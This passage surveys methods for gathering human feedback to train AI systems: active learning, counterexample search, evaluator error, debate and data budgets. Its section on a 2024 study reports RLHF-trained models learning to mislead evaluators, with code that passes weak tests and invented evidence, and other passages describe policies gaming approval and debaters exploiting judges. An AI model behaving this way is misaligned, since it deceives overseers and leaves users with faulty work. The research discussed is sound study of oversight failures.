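In a second experiment, with a simulated robot, Cakmak and Thomaz asked ten people to use as few examples as possible, but this hardly improved their choices. Ten others received the five-example recipe. Only one of them taught the concept with five examples, but the estimated time for the robot to classify everything correctly was 56 seconds, compared with 86 without instructions. The researchers suggest that people should provide the positive examples and the robot should ask about possible negative ones.

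Some people don't vary their examples at all. *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020) found that non-experts teaching an object recogniser mostly chose clear, representative examples. Some thought consistency meant giving the recogniser several identical examples.

When a user edits a draft, the original version is already close to the ideal negative example. If a support agent changes only the sentence with the wrong deadline, the two versions differ in one respect, and the agent didn't have to think about teaching the system. This may be part of why CH-Wang's model learned more from step-by-step rewrites than from plain comparisons.

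### Questions about uncertain cases

In active learning, the system chooses what to ask. Many methods pick the examples the system is least sure about. If a proxy gives a probability p that a person will prefer draft A to draft B, the system can ask about pairs where p is close to 50%. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) uses p(1 − p) as a quick measure of how informative a pair is, which gives 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for one where p is 90%.

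In a simulated tournament that ranked 100 items, this rule needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons, whereas a Bradley-Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to produce a better ranking. But the simulation treated every comparison as equal effort, and people may take longer over close pairs. It also ranked a fixed set of items, while a reward model has to score drafts it has never seen.

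Close pairs also get less reliable answers. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that an answer matches the person's settled view about 71% of the time on a close pair and 85% on a clear one. The information in an answer, in bits, is:

```
information = H(chance that the person answers A) − H(chance of a mistaken answer)
H(x) = −x log2(x) − (1 − x) log2(1 − x)
```

For a close pair with p at 50%, this gives 1 − H(0.29), or 0.13 bits. For a clear pair where the proxy gives A a 90% probability, the chance that the person answers A is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, and the answer provides 0.15 bits. Once human error is included, asking about the close pair is no more informative than asking about the clear one.

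This calculation assumes that the pairs the proxy is uncertain about are also close calls for people. But a proxy may be uncertain because its training data included nothing similar. A person may then find the pair easy to judge, and the answer may improve the proxy a lot. To find such pairs, the developer can train several proxies on different samples of the answers and ask people about pairs for which the proxies' predictions differ. If all the proxies predict 50%, the drafts are probably similar in quality.

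Neither approach finds errors that the proxy makes with confidence. In the best-of-N example, the proxy scores a false refund promise far above almost any other draft, so a system that looks for pairs with similar scores would rarely select one. Several proxies trained on the same customers' answers would probably make the same mistake.

Query selection has also had mixed results with language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection of training pairs for DPO, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of fresh responses from the model being trained, and AI judges labelled the pairs. The active method first chose the prompts where the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the model's implied scores. It didn't consistently improve the judges' verdicts on the trained models,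 and each round took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

The active method sometimes prevented a loss of accuracy. With two of the judges, random selection lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on general tests by an average of 10 points for one judge and 12 for the other, though results varied widely between runs. The active method kept accuracy almost unchanged. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

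Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's fresh responses are so informative that a random sample is hard to improve on. They tested only one method and did not involve people. If each answer took a person 7 minutes, a modest reduction in the number of answers could justify 20 times the computing time, but the experiments found no reliable reduction. However, the most efficient version in the Google DeepMind experiments chose its own pairs, so a better selection rule might still help.

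### Asking for a counterexample

Binary search also fails when the cases that matter form a small group in the middle of the list. Suppose the team passes on only ten consecutive requests out of the 1,000, perhaps because they fall in a range that fraudsters favour. When the team answers "handle" for a request, the system can't tell whether the ten lie above or below it. The system has to try every tenth request until it hits the group, which can take about 100 labels, and then needs up to four more to find exactly where the group starts. If someone on the team points to any one of the ten, the system can skip the first search.

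Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, turn this into a general method with two kinds of request. In a Label request, the system picks an example and the person labels it. In a Search request, the person looks for a counterexample, meaning a case that the system gets wrong. When labels are always correct, the method works roughly as follows:

1. The system starts with the simplest possible rule, such as "no request needs a manager".
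2. It asks a person for an example that contradicts every rule it is still considering.
3. If the person finds one, the system moves to a more complicated type of rule, such as "one group of requests needs a manager".
4. It uses Label requests to rule out most rules of that type, then asks for another counterexample.
5. If the person can't find one, the system lowers the error it will tolerate and continues with more Label requests. It stops when the error is low enough.

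For a rule made up of k separate groups and a target error of ε, the method needs at most k + log2(1/ε) searches, or about 13 for three groups and an error of 0.1%. Without a search, the number of labels needed to find one group can grow in proportion to 1/ε, doubling each time the target error is halved. Once the system has an example from the group, halving the error adds only about one label for each end of the group.

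Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that for any Label request, some Search request narrows down the possible rules at least as much. They still recommend labels when labels make progress, because searching usually takes people longer.

The proofs assume that the person will find a counterexample whenever one exists, so failing to find one counts as proof that there are none. The counterexample must also contradict all the remaining rules, not just the rule the system is currently using. Its label must match the best available rule, so a freak exception could mislead the system. The researchers think this last assumption is reasonable for clear cases, such as obvious hate speech that got through a filter. The first assumption is less realistic, since an agent who spends ten minutes looking for a false refund promise may easily miss one.

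### When the important cases are rare

Whether it's worth asking people for examples depends on how often random items contain what the system needs. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) taught a robot spatial concepts such as "near" and "above". If a simulator places two objects at random, one will seldom be above the other. A person can either label random scenes until one shows the concept or arrange the objects to show it.

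An expert user labelled 100 scenes in 2 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each, and made 100 examples in 10 minutes, or 6 seconds each. The time it takes to find a positive example by labelling is 1.2 seconds divided by the share of scenes that are positive:

| Share of random scenes that are positive | Labelling time per positive example | Time to make one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 seconds | 6 seconds |
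| 20% | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 7% | 17 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1% | 2 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 0.1% | 20 minutes | 6 seconds |

Making positive examples is therefore quicker when fewer than 1 in 5 random scenes is positive. For seven of the nine concepts, an average of about 7% of random scenes were positive. In general, the break-even share is the time to label an item divided by the time to make a positive one. If labelling a support message takes 10 seconds and writing a realistic one about a misread refund policy takes 3 minutes, writing is quicker when fewer than 1 in 18 messages is about a misread refund policy.

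Lin, Mausam and Weld got the same 1-in-5 ratio from the prices they set in *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries*. They priced a label at $0.03 and a positive example written or found by a worker at $0.15. If 2% of items are positive, getting a positive example by labelling costs $1.50 on average, ten times as much as asking a worker for one.

A system also needs negative examples, which labelling provides along the way. When positives are rare, the developer can get negatives for free by assuming that random items are negative. If 1 item in 100 is positive, only 1% of these labels are wrong. Lin and colleagues found that combining these negatives with positive examples from workers worked best at that ratio. When half the items were positive, ordinary random labelling was far better. They also paid workers $0.10 to turn a positive example into a negative one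 with as small a change as possible. An ideal teacher would provide these near misses, but they used up so much of the budget that the method never performed best. Edits by support staff may be better value because the staff make them anyway.

Good queries can reduce the need for people to make examples. Bobu and colleagues had the system ask for labels on a mix of random scenes, scenes near its current boundary, and slightly altered copies of positives it had already found. Accuracy could reach 80% with 500 labels, which would take 10 minutes at 1.2 seconds each. With human-chosen examples and simple questions, such as whether the size of the objects matters, most concepts stopped improving after 200 to 300 examples, which would take 20 to 30 minutes. But the study simulated the human answers, and it drew the "human" examples at random from equal numbers of positives and negatives. Real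 people might have picked more repetitive ones. The timings come from a single expert user.

Choosing examples at random or by model uncertainty works poorly when the target is extremely rare. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) worked on finding web pages unsuitable for advertisements. Some categories made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million pages. Even at 1 in 10,000, finding one by random labelling would take about 28 hours at 10 seconds a page. Uncertainty-based queries did little better when positives were scarce, because a model trained without examples of hate speech won't necessarily assign high uncertainty to a page that contains it.

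In their tests, explicit search was much more effective than active learning on highly unbalanced data. They simulated search by drawing random pages from those already known to be positive, so it found a fair sample and not just the most obvious cases. Their company, AdSafe Media, used real analysts and found that combining search with active-learning queries worked better than either alone.

### Prompted and unprompted feedback on a robot

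People can also choose when to comment. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this in a virtual-reality workshop. Participants sorted objects from crates while a humanoid robot carried the crates around them. They answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group of 23 could open the question whenever they liked. Another group of 21 saw it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

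The prompted group gave about nine answers each, and the unprompted group, who chose when to answer, gave about five. The researchers found no credible difference in mental load or in time per answer. However, 93% of the prompted group's answers were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted group's, so people gave about 0.6 thumbs-down each with prompts and 1.2 without.

Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. In the unprompted group, each one-unit rise in the normalised safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. In the prompted group, it multiplied them by only 1.07, which is almost no relationship. The difference between the groups was credible but imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 1.9 for the gap in log-odds.

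Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that physical danger affected unprompted answers more, but the evidence is weak. The interval includes zero, and if a thumbs-up is coded as 1, as it seems to be elsewhere in the analysis, the estimate is in the opposite direction.

The prompts' timing and wording may have put them at a disadvantage. They appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, when people may have felt pleased with it. The robots also stopped automatically within 1 metre of anyone, so the distance was always literally "sufficient", even if it felt too close. A prompt straight after a near miss might have worked better.

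The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback. These four were probably in the unprompted group, and a system that relies on volunteered feedback would get none from people like them. All the participants came from the institute that ran the study, and nobody trained a robot on their answers. The experiment therefore supports letting people speak up when something bothers them, but it doesn't show that a robot would learn more from their comments.

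### Training a proxy on volunteered examples

Volunteered feedback is a skewed sample of what people think. Suppose the drafter writes 1,000 replies, of which 100 are bad. Staff comment on 30% of the bad replies and 2% of the good ones, which gives 30 complaints and 18 compliments. If a proxy is trained on these comments to predict whether a reply is bad, 63% of its examples will be bad replies, compared with 10% of all replies, so it could learn to predict faults too often.

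If the developer knows how often people comment, they can correct for this by giving each example a weight:

```
weight = 1 / chance that someone comments on a reply of this kind
```

The 30 complaints then count as 30 / 0.3 = 100 bad replies, and the 18 compliments as 18 / 0.02 = 900 good ones. To estimate the chances that staff report a bad or good reply, the developer needs them to judge a random sample that includes replies nobody mentioned. A random sample of 200 would put the share of bad replies at 10%, give or take about 4 percentage points. Weights can't help with a fault that staff never report, because there are no reports to weight. Cursor Tab largely avoids the problem, since its users accept or reject every suggestion they see.

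The developer also needs a random sample to test the proxy. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* used simulated users to show that searching for rare positive documents can help a classifier get started without making it worse on other documents. But samples that aren't random, including those selected by queries, give a biased estimate of how well the classifier works. The developer can therefore train the proxy on staff complaints and uncertain pairs, and use a separate random set to estimate how often it is right on ordinary drafts.

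Once the proxy works reasonably well, it can score every draft that nobody commented on and help choose the next queries. Drafts that it scores badly but staff sent unchanged are good candidates, because either the proxy is wrong or the staff missed something. A search request can find bad drafts that the proxy scores highly. The developer shows staff the highest-scoring drafts and asks them to find one that should never reach a customer.

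## Whether people can do or check the task without help

Staff can report a bad draft only if they recognise that it is bad, which is a different skill from writing a good one. Many people can hear that a singer is out of tune but can't sing. A lawyer who can easily draft a contract may need almost as long to check somebody else's as to write one. The right kind of feedback depends on whether people can do the task or check it.

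| Can people do the task? | Can they check a result cheaply? | Example | Feedback that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Telling a customer when a parcel will arrive | Edits and comparisons, plus a few demonstrations to start |
| No | Yes | Making a simulated robot do a backflip | Comparisons |
| Yes | No | Summarising a long book | Demonstrations, or checks of small parts |
| No | No | Diagnosing a rare disease | Laboratory results and other confirmed outcomes |

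The same task can belong in different rows for different people. A support agent may be unable to write or check a reply about tax law, while a tax adviser can do both.

Christiano and colleagues note that learning from demonstrations doesn't work directly when people can't easily demonstrate the behaviour, as with a robot that has many joints and isn't shaped like a person. In the backflip task, people could still see which of two clips looked more like a backflip. They could also mark a pair as impossible to compare, which excluded it from the training data. If people often choose that option, they probably can't check the task. Rarely choosing it doesn't show that they can, because people can be sure of an answer and still be wrong.

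A 90,000-word book takes about 6 hours to read at 250 words a minute. People can judge whether a summary is clear without reading the book, but not whether it gets the plot right. Someone who has read the book could also write a summary in perhaps another hour, so if the developer needs feedback on only one summary, the reader should write one as a demonstration. Comparisons become practical when the same reader judges many summaries of the same book. Judging thirty summaries at 10 minutes each adds 5 hours to the 6 hours of reading, which averages 22 minutes per summary, including the reading.

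### When a person should simply do the task

A draft saves time only if checking it is much quicker than writing a reply. Suppose checking takes c seconds, writing from scratch takes w seconds, and staff throw away a share q of the drafts and write their own. The average time per message is:

```
time with a draft = c + q × w
```

A draft saves time when c is less than (1 − q) × w, where c is the time to check a draft, q is the share of drafts that staff discard, and w is the time to write a reply without one. If a two-line reply takes 25 seconds to write and 20 seconds to check, and staff discard 30% of drafts, the average time with a draft is 27.5 seconds, so staff should write the reply themselves. If a longer reply takes 5 minutes to write and 1 minute to check, the average with a draft at the same discard rate is 2.5 minutes, half the time it takes without one.

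Each reply that staff write is also a demonstration that takes no extra work to collect. If the developer eventually wants the system to send short replies unchecked, a few months of these demonstrations may be enough to train it. The formula also leaves out the harm from errors that staff miss, which can easily outweigh a few seconds saved.

### Comparing six kinds of feedback

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, but people who can do the task can provide other kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (February 2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues compared six kinds on ten simulated tasks, including making robots walk and driving a car on a motorway. They used expert agents and each task's true reward to simulate ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They also simulated descriptions, which each gave an average reward to a group of similar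 situations and actions, and comparisons of two descriptions.

Researchers trained reward models on 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback, then trained new agents against them. The two kinds of description generally worked best, though demonstrations did better on a swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. On three tasks, some kinds produced agents as good as the experts, but on others, such as a four-legged walker, every kind fell well short of training on the true reward.

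Reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections matched the true reward less closely than those trained on other kinds of feedback. Even so, the models trained on demonstrations produced nearly expert agents on a humanoid walking task. On a four-legged walking task, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the agents remained mediocre. A developer who compares reward models only by how well they predict known scores could therefore choose the wrong one.

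Metz and colleagues also added random error to the feedback. In the two tasks where they show the effect, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. A combination of all six kinds of reward model matched the best single kind on one running task but did no better than average on another.

Developers can use these results to compare the value of different kinds of feedback when people can supply them. The simulated people could do all ten tasks expertly and, before the researchers added noise, judge them without error, so all ten belong in the first row of the table. The researchers also used the same number of examples of each kind, although a demonstration can take a person many times as long as a rating. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions, the most successful kind, would be hard to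 collect from real people. The experiment is a good reason to try demonstrations and corrections where staff can provide them, but it can't show how feedback performs when people make mistakes they don't notice.

### Errors that people miss

Suppose 70 of every 100 drafts are correct. Staff wrongly reject 10% of the correct drafts and miss the error in 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 63 correct drafts and 12 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 75%, and 16% of the approved drafts are wrong.

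Now suppose training rewards approval, and the policy learns to make only errors that staff miss. It still gets 30 drafts in 100 wrong, but staff approve all 30, along with the same 63 correct drafts. Approval rises to 93% although the drafts are no more accurate, and 32% of the approved drafts are wrong.

In general, if a is the share of outputs that are correct, r is the share of correct ones that people reject, and m is the share of wrong ones that they miss, then:

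```
approval = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × m
```

The share of drafts that are correct (a) can't be calculated from the approval rate alone, because the share of incorrect drafts that staff approve (m) is unknown. If staff reject 10% of correct drafts (r), an approval rate of 75% could mean that 83% of drafts are correct and staff catch every error, or that only 25% are correct and staff miss 70% of the errors.

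More answers from the same staff would only measure the approval rate more precisely. The margin of error shrinks from about 8 points with 100 answers to less than 1 point with 10,000, but m stays the same. If three people miss errors independently, a majority vote cuts the share of approved drafts that are wrong from 16% to 13%, but it can't catch an error that all three miss.

A better-fitted proxy doesn't help either, because even a perfect one would predict the mistaken approvals. In this example, staff approve 90% of correct drafts but 100% of drafts with a hidden error, so the proxy would score the wrong drafts higher, and further training could replace correct drafts with wrong ones. Real staff would probably reject some of the wrong drafts for other reasons, such as tone. If they rejected 10% of them, the proxy would score both kinds of draft the same, and training wouldn't favor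 the correct ones.

Using human feedback directly has the same problem. Users who favour agreeable replies cause a similar failure, but they may be able to see the fault if asked to look for it, whereas looking harder may not be enough to find a hidden error.

### A 2024 experiment on convincing mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and accuracy separately.

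In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read. The 35 evaluators, all experienced readers, had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and ten students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

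The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and one to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

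| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this kind of question | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reward model for general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

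Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. On programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the share of wrong judgements by 14.4 points. If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, nearly all the extra approvals would have gone to programs that didn't work.

The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely more on tests, and broken programs could pass every test they wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, yet it passed all the evaluators' tests while the earlier model's program failed at once. On the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented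 more believable evidence.

Imitating the evaluators more closely would probably not have solved the programming problem. The two-test reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's judgements. True correctness correlated with people's judgements at only 0.49. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is the best evidence in the paper that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

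The models had 7 billion parameters and are now very old, so we can learn little about current systems from the percentages. The evaluators also worked under tight time limits. However, the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being small, and a more capable model could make errors that are harder to spot.

### Help from critiques and debates

A developer can help people check outputs, for example by having a language model write critiques that list possible faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critic sometimes invents problems. Suppose staff check 100 drafts, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. Critiques cut the share of wrong drafts that staff approve from 40% to 20%, but false alarms raise the share of correct drafts they reject from 10% to 20%. Staff would then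 approve 56 correct drafts and 6 wrong ones. The share of approved drafts that are wrong would fall from 16% to about 10%, but staff would also reject 14 correct drafts instead of 7.

People who read the same critique may also make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people used one AI-written critique to rate a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, the narrower range could be chance, but the critique may have anchored their opinions. If so, their agreement is no longer evidence that they are right. Staff should record a verdict before and after they see the critique, so that the developer can see how far it moved them and, where the right answer is known, whether it moved them towards it.

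In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as past supersonic aircraft. Each question had one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward. By design, about half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject.

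| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser argues for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Several people read a debate and vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser had to defend the false statement in half of the sessions, so the effects of persuasive arguments on accuracy would tend to cancel out. Group discussion didn't help either. People who had read a debate were right 63.0% of the time before they discussed it and 62.2% afterwards.

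The gains from debate and voting were statistically significant, but the evidence for a difference between debate and the adviser is weaker. The percentages imply groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for the adviser, so the 9-point difference between their final scores could plausibly be from −6 to 24 points. An accuracy of 57.6% is also poor for a training label, since guessing gives 50%. The developer would pay someone to read up to 600 words and get a wrong label 42% of the time.

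Confidence helped to identify the better answers. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of answers were right, compared with 75.0% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were only about a quarter of the total. But confidence may be a less useful filter after a model is trained. In the 2024 experiment, evaluators accepted more of the question-answering model's wrong answers with complete confidence after it was trained.

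AI judges had mixed results. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with assigned human personas were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. The two studies used different questions and models, so a developer can't assume that debate will help AI judges more than people, or the reverse.

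Carro and colleagues also report mixed results from earlier debate experiments. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues didn't train their own debaters to win debates. In other work they cite, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge improved its accuracy on mathematics but also learned to exploit its mistakes, so a developer who trains with debate still needs some questions with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

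### Diagnoses that most doctors miss

On some tasks, the people available are wrong more often than the system. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of physicians worked through 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

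Suppose a developer trained such a system by asking a physician to diagnose each hard case and rewarding the system when the two agreed. Out of 100 cases, the system would be right in 83 and the physician in 36, so the system would learn to imitate a less accurate diagnostician. The developer would mark at least 47 of the system's correct diagnoses as wrong, and as many as 64 if the system and the physician were right on mostly different cases.

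The study didn't test whether physicians can check a diagnosis that someone else suggests, which may be much easier than finding it. A physician who hadn't considered a rare infection might recognise it once the system names it and points to the relevant test. But the physician might also accept a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation, as the evaluators did in the 2024 experiment. Unless developers measure how often this happens, they can't treat a physician's approval as proof that a diagnosis is correct.

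The researchers themselves didn't rely on opinion. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the method in an earlier version of the study:

1. The system or physician receives a summary of two or three sentences.
2. They ask questions and order tests, and a language model with access to the full case reveals each finding only on request.
3. They commit to a diagnosis.
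4. An AI judge compares it with the published final diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would remain largely the same.

A task that is very hard to check by opinion can be fairly easy to check against a confirmed answer. With the published diagnosis as an answer key, the AI judge only has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same illness. On 56 diagnoses from the system and 56 from physicians, the judge and in-house physicians disagreed on only five. Cohen's kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians'. In four of the five disagreements, the in-house physicians thought the judge had been too strict.

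These figures compare the system with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams that might handle such cases in a hospital. They also don't show that patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. When the two differ, the researchers will need later test results or the course of the illness to find out which assessment was right.

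### What reliable checking costs

People can often check a task reliably if they have the right expertise or enough time, if the task is split into smaller pieces, or if they can wait to see the outcome. Each of these takes more time or money than getting a quick opinion.

Suppose an expert approves only 10% of wrong drafts, while other staff approve 40%, and both reject correct drafts equally often. Using the expert lowers the approval rate from 75% to 66%, but only 4.5% of approved drafts are wrong. If the expert takes 10 minutes per draft and other staff take 1, checking 100 drafts takes about 17 hours instead of less than 2, and the expert's wage is higher. Experts can also be wrong, so the developer should test them on tasks with known answers too.

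The correct answers in the 2024 reading task came from three to five people who had no time limit. If each spent 15 minutes reading the passage, a question would take 45 to 75 minutes of work, or 15 to 25 times the 3 minutes that the evaluators had. The evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement, or $1 a minute. At that rate, a reliable answer would cost $45 to $75.

Extra time helps people judge only if they can see the evidence. One of the reward models in that experiment learned from a study whose judges had no time limit but could not see the source text. The policy trained against that reward model still became more misleading.

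People can check the summary of a long book in smaller pieces. A reader can check the summary of a 3,000-word chapter in about 15 minutes, including the time to read the chapter. Thirty readers taking one chapter each could check a whole book at the same time, though their work would total 7.5 hours, which is longer than one person would take to read the book. They could also miss an error that involves several chapters, such as a summary that leaves out a minor character who turns out to be the murderer, so a final reader would have to check how the pieces fit together.

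For programs, the pieces can be tests. The programming problems in the 2024 experiment had an average of 34 tests each, which people wrote with no time limit. Writing tests takes skilled work, but the developer can then run them on a million programs with no further human effort. For the reply drafter, staff could check the refund deadline against the written policy separately from the tone. The deadline check might take 30 seconds, and a simple program could do it if the policy is clear enough.

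A support team can check a decision later by seeing whether the customer complained or a manager reversed a refund. This information is often free, but it may take weeks to arrive. If it arrives after 30 days and the developer updates the policy every week, the feedback is about four versions out of date. Outcomes can also be misleading, since an angry customer may complain about a correct refusal and a customer who receives an undeserved refund probably won't complain. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but only some patients are biopsied, and they may differ from the rest.

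When people need help to do or check a task, reliable answers are often too slow or scarce to use for rewarding every output directly. This strengthens the case for a proxy, but the developer has to train the proxy on those reliable answers. A proxy trained on 1,000 expert checks can learn to penalise a kind of error that reviewers would mark as correct in 100,000 quick approvals.

The developer also needs to keep measuring how often staff miss errors, since training can change that rate. For example, experts could check 200 randomly chosen approved drafts before and after each major update, which would take about 33 hours per round at 10 minutes a draft. If 16% are wrong, the margin of error is about 5 points, so a rise to 32% would be obvious even if the approval rate had gone up.

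## Spending a fixed budget on people, on AI judges or on both

Suppose the developer of the reply drafter has $1,000 to spend. That buys 769 comparisons from people at $1.30 each, or roughly 98,000 from an AI judge at about 1 cent each, a price that includes writing the drafts. Banerjee and colleagues at Georgia Tech used these prices in an experiment that spent the same amount on people as on AI models. Earlier studies had usually given both the same number of examples.

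### Equal budgets from $100 upwards

The experiments used three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) on two tasks, giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses in its data, then trained on the comparisons with DPO.

The human comparisons came from public datasets. For the synthetic ones, an 8-billion-parameter model generated a conversation or a post and wrote two responses. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged each pair 32 times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and the response it chose most often won. This cost 1.02 cents per pair for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries.

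Both sources got budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and people also got one of $13,000, enough for 10,000 comparisons. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's responses with reference responses on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which gpt-oss-20b preferred the trained model's response.

Synthetic data helped quickly and then stopped helping. On helpfulness, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, and on summaries within the first $100. Spending $1,000 lowered Olmo's win rate on helpfulness from 88% to 79%, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues recommend watching that share during training, since it costs almost nothing to measure, and running a full evaluation if it jumps.

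Human data did very little at the budgets where synthetic data did most of its work. At $13,000, the best human dataset for helpfulness overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human comparisons and 72% with synthetic ones. Qwen could already summarise before training, and a small amount of human data made it worse:

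| Human comparisons of summaries | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A developer who stopped at $1,000 would have paid to damage the model.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixtures at $13,000, with 95% to 99% of the money going to people. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that a 5% share bought about 64,000 of them for helpfulness, compared with 9,500 human ones. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources used alone. On summaries, Llama's mixtures won 52% to 56% of the time, less often than either source alone. But the researchers only pooled the two kinds of pairs and did not use the human comparisons to check or correct the synthetic ones.

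### Problems with the comparison

Banerjee and colleagues estimated the price of a human comparison from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. They divided the labour cost, at least $60,000, by the number of conversations. They found that their conclusions held at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but that range is narrow. At 10 cents, the lowest price reported for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 10,000 human comparisons would have cost $1,000. For the same quality on helpfulness, synthetic data would then have been only a few times cheaper, instead of 30 or more.

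Synthetic pairs could also be made cheaper. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the full helpfulness set, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. A single vote would have matched the majority about 92% of the time and cut the price to about a twentieth of a cent per pair. Cheaper pairs would not have improved the models' best performance, though, because the models stopped improving long before the budget was spent.

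An AI judge scored the results, and it may favour the same kinds of response as the AI judge that labelled the synthetic data. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts per task. It agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% on summaries, about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests the judge is generally competent, but 50 verdicts are too few to reveal a modest preference for synthetic style. Its instructions for summaries also said that a response should lose to a shorter one if it was longer than the post or repeated itself. Models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, and those trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92. Length can't fully explain the results, because the mixtures produced the shortest summaries and still did badly.

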